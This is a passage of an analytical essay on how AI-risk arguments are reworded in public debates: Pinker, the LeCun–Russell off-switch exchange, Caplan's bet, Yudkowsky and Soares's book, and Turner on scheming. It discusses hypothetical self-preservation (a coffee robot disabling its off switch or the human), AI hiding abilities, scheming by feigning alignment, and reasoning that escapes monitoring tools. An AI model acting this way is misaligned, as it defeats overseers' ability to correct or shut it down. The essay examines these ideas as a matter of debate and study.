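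ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes a later wording in which Pinker calls a machine "artificially stupid" if it pursues paperclips while "oblivious to every other goal". "Oblivious" could mean that the machine doesn't know about the other goals or doesn't care about them. If not caring is a kind of stupidity, then being intelligent includes having the right goals, which would contradict Pinker's earlier claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence.

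The part of the objection about testing still holds, because developers do test their systems and Bostrom's sentence about the programmers' mistake gives no reason why tests would miss it. Testing is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's later account, in which the AI hides some of its abilities. Pinker's point that a machine would be an "impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation also holds, because the machine would need factories to make its chips, and no version of the paperclip story explains how it gets them.

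The public quarrel that followed did not address either of the book's objections. According to Morris (2018) in Fortune, Pinker said on a podcast that if the entrepreneur Elon Musk really feared AI, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk answered that Pinker didn't understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's, and general AI, which is a fair reply to the remark about cars.

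### Coffee and the off switch

In 2019 several leading AI researchers argued on Facebook about whether machines would protect themselves. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves their comments. The argument began after Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in an article that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". The first commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that power and survival help with almost any goal, so an AI told to make money would resist shutdown "unless we do something special to counteract this". Omohundro had included nearly the same condition when he described his "drives".

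Russell then described a toy problem without the condition. A robot earns 1 point for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A human has a probability p of switching it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot can expect 1 − p points if it leaves the human alone, compared with 1 point if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button whenever p is above zero, though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct. Russell said nobody could answer this, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

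Russell, LeCun and Zador were each right about their own version of the problem. LeCun answered by changing the objective. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. If harming the human loses the robot L points, pressing the button is worth 1 − L, and the robot leaves the human alone as long as L is larger than p. Zador changed the robot's surroundings. If people would retaliate and stop the robot with probability r, pressing the button is worth 1 − r, and the robot gains by pressing it only when r is smaller than p.

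Zador also remarked that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. The robot would still earn the full point under LeCun's penalty, since the forcefield harms nobody. Russell replied that people want to prevent forcefields like this too. The designers could add a penalty for forcefields, but they would then have to think of the next trick. So the real disagreement was over whether designers can foresee enough tricks, or correct the objective after missing one.

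Restoring "unless explicitly counteracted" to Omohundro's claim affects both sides of the debate. The sentence about horns does not refute the claim, because Omohundro derived self-protection from having a goal, not from a built-in urge to dominate. But LeCun's case for safeguards still holds, since a safeguard is a way of counteracting the drive. Russell's toy problem also holds. His earlier claim to *Vanity Fair* that a robot fetching coffee is "going to kill you" if you threaten it on the way fails, because the robot would do that only if its designers had left out a large enough penalty.

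LeCun's best proposal was to let people update a machine's objective whenever it causes harm. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Omohundro's argument about goals would have helped here, because it explains why an agent that plans to achieve its objective has a reason to resist such a change, which Facebook's software did not.

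This is a demonstrated case of people talking past each other, but it did little harm because they found the real question within a single thread. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell would not. LeCun proposed that they differed over the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which was a fair reply in 2019 but no longer is, because AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves.

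### A list of premises and a bet

Caplan asked why unfriendly AI should worry anyone more than other possible disasters. Yudkowsky (2016) answered with a list of premises and asked which ones Caplan denied. Caplan's full reply to the premise about instrumental convergence was "Agree".

Caplan could agree with Yudkowsky and keep his own view, because Yudkowsky had made his point almost entirely through the example of a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't hate people but can use their atoms. Anyone can agree that such a machine would be deadly without expecting anybody to build one. Bostrom's thesis is that agents with a wide range of goals are likely to pursue the same means. If Caplan had accepted that, he would have had trouble maintaining that dangerous AIs will come only from governments that make them on purpose. A reader pointed out much the same problem in the comments. Yudkowsky used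 the example in place of the thesis, so the claim Caplan agreed to was too weak to support Yudkowsky's conclusion.

Restoring Bostrom's wording to the first premise, by contrast, strengthens Caplan's complaint about a "flimsy reason to worry", because the premise is then only a claim about what is possible in principle.

Caplan also disputed the premise that AI might gain abilities very rapidly. He complained that every scenario includes a "possibility" of this and asked for a probability and a date. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that only probabilities matter, and said he seemed to be planning for between 8 and 40 years. Caplan (2017) then announced a bet. He paid Yudkowsky $100 and will receive $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

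Doubling money in thirteen years is a return of about 5.5 per cent a year. If Caplan could have earned 3 per cent after inflation elsewhere, the bet was worth making as long as he put the chance of doom by 2030 below about 27 per cent. The bet removes the vagueness he complained about, but it can't show which premise is wrong. Yudkowsky could also lose it and still be right about doom by 2040.

### The 2025 book

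Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has "no single text" for critics to answer, and they treat the book as the closest thing to one. But refuting the book would not refute Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that some AI systems seek power.

Collier argued in *More Was Possible* that the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman AI, which they barely defend. Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quoting an earlier wording of the review in which Collier had called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". According to Harms, MIRI had long talked about such an explosion, but Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story in which the AI can't improve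 itself much until after humanity has lost control. He added that slow progress doesn't guarantee a second chance, just as people who know a great deal about spacecraft may still get only one attempt at deflecting an asteroid.

Clara Collier conceded in a comment that her most extreme wording was "not accurate". In effect, she applied the substitution test to her own objection, and a weaker version survived. She now objected that the book's argument requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, since otherwise people could learn how to control it by studying its predecessors. This counts against the certainty in the book's title but not against the danger. Collier said she would have agreed with a book that claimed only an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die.

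Harms had also argued that experience with weaker AIs is not experience with "It", which he defined as a misaligned superintelligence *capable* of taking over the world. Collier answered that this definition assumes what Harms needed to show. A machine could outthink every human expert and still fail to take over, perhaps because designing a biological weapon requires slow laboratory experiments. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly accuses the book's authors of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence.

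A smaller mistake in the same discussion was harmless. Collier wrote that Sable, the AI in the book's story, develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning in numbers instead of words. Another commenter objected that Sable's engineers had built this in from the start. A third pointed out that Sable's thinking later changes so much that the engineers' monitoring tools stop working, which supports Collier's criticism equally well.

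Sometimes the book's defenders changed its claim. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had criticised the book, answered that the book did not argue for a "10% chance of ruin" and that he was not arguing against one. He was right. A 10 per cent chance of ruin would justify a great deal of caution, but an argument for it does not defend the claim that everyone dies. MacAskill also had to deny that he wanted people to race to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

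### Thousands of hours of theorems

In a 2024 essay on the website where he writes as TurnTrout, Turner estimated that errors in founding texts had wasted "tens of thousands of researcher-hours", including thousands of his own that he spent proving theorems about power-seeking. He gives no calculation for the total, but his account of his own time is good evidence that a mistaken idea can misdirect research.

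But the idea Turner blames comes from the source text itself, not a folklore version of it. He quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal" and therefore looked unpromising as a way to build safe AI. Turner objects, as he had to his own theorems, that reward doesn't automatically become the system's goal, and adds that reinforcement learning has since become one of the best tools for alignment. Checking the source text might therefore not have saved him the time he lost.

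The folklore may have begun earlier. Turner guesses that engineers in the 1950s spoke reasonably of minimising cost in their own problems, that later researchers turned this into a slogan about agents that maximise reward, and that Bostrom repeated it. He quotes a 1996 work by the computer scientist Michael Littman, who wrote that the purpose of an agent's actions is to maximise reward "in the problems I consider", a qualifier missing from the slogan. If Turner is right, researchers lost years of work because that qualifier was dropped, but for now this is only plausible.

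Another dispute in the same essay requires the substitution test. Some researchers worry about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while it pursues a goal of its own. One argument is that far more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave honestly, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner responds with the example of a neural network that researchers trained on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Among all the functions that fit those 992 sums, the ones that get most other sums wrong vastly outnumber the ones that get them right. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, yet networks do learn to generalise.

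A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, objected that the argument's usual proponents don't endorse counting functions. By Turner's account, one proponent, Evan Hubinger, said he had always meant something else, such as counting the settings of a network's parameters that would produce a schemer. The addition example doesn't refute that version, because the settings that produce correct addition may be comparatively common. Turner can still reply that nobody knows how to do the new count, but that would make the argument unsupported, not invalid. So Turner, a critic of careless founding texts, may have refuted a version of the argument that its proponents disown, although in the passage he was answering, Carlsmith wrote only that there are "more" schemers, without specifying what to count.

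Turner also excluded AI that developers deliberately train to act as an autonomous agent, an exclusion that matters much more now than it did in 2024. Anyone who cites the essay to show that today's agents won't scheme has left out that exclusion.

### Can a changed version be better?

Someone could fairly reply that most of this history doesn't matter, because an argument is as good as its premises and logic, whoever thought of it first. If Russell's argument about the coffee robot is sound, nobody needs to know that Omohundro had used a chess robot. A simple story can also draw people to a real problem. Collier, who disliked the book, thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky. She also mentions two prominent bloggers who recommended the book to general readers despite disagreeing with some of its details.

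A later wording can even improve on the source. Thorstad quotes the researchers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who attribute to Bostrom a version of instrumental convergence in which goals such as survival are "instrumentally useful for achieving almost any final goal". This overstates Bostrom's claim, which was about a "wide range" of goals. But it also leaves out his hasty step from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. The omission helps readers, because a writer who wants to take that step has to argue for it separately.

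This reply is right about most of the exchanges above. LeCun and Russell reached the real question without going back to Omohundro, and Collier and Harms made progress by correcting each other. The reply fails when the source is the reason to believe the claim. Anyone can check the coffee calculation without trusting Russell, but few readers of Hadshar's 2023 review could check the "formal proofs" she gave as one reason to expect power-seeking. Turner and colleagues had warned that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. The review therefore claimed more support from the proofs than they gave, though its conclusion was modest enough to hold without that support.

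Sceptics also claim support from people who don't share their view. Pinker argued that engineers will make AI safe as a matter of course, and quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", just about building bridges. He also listed Russell among experts who dismiss the threat. After a critic in Salon objected, Pinker (2019) defended the choice in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, pointing out that Russell had written "there are reasons for optimism" and listed five. But a person can be hopeful about solving a problem and still think it serious. In the Facebook exchange Russell said, "We need to change the way we do AI," which suggests he didn't think engineers already had the problem under control. Pinker's argument about testing doesn't need Russell's support, but his claim about what experts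 believe is weaker without it.

A simplified story like the paperclip one can persuade people that AI might be dangerous, but it is also a poor basis for choosing a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight chips cost about $240,000 at the price Harms gives. Collier argues that this limit follows only from particular beliefs, such as that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can keep in check. Someone who expects many competing AIs to improve gradually might accept the same warning and prefer a different policy.
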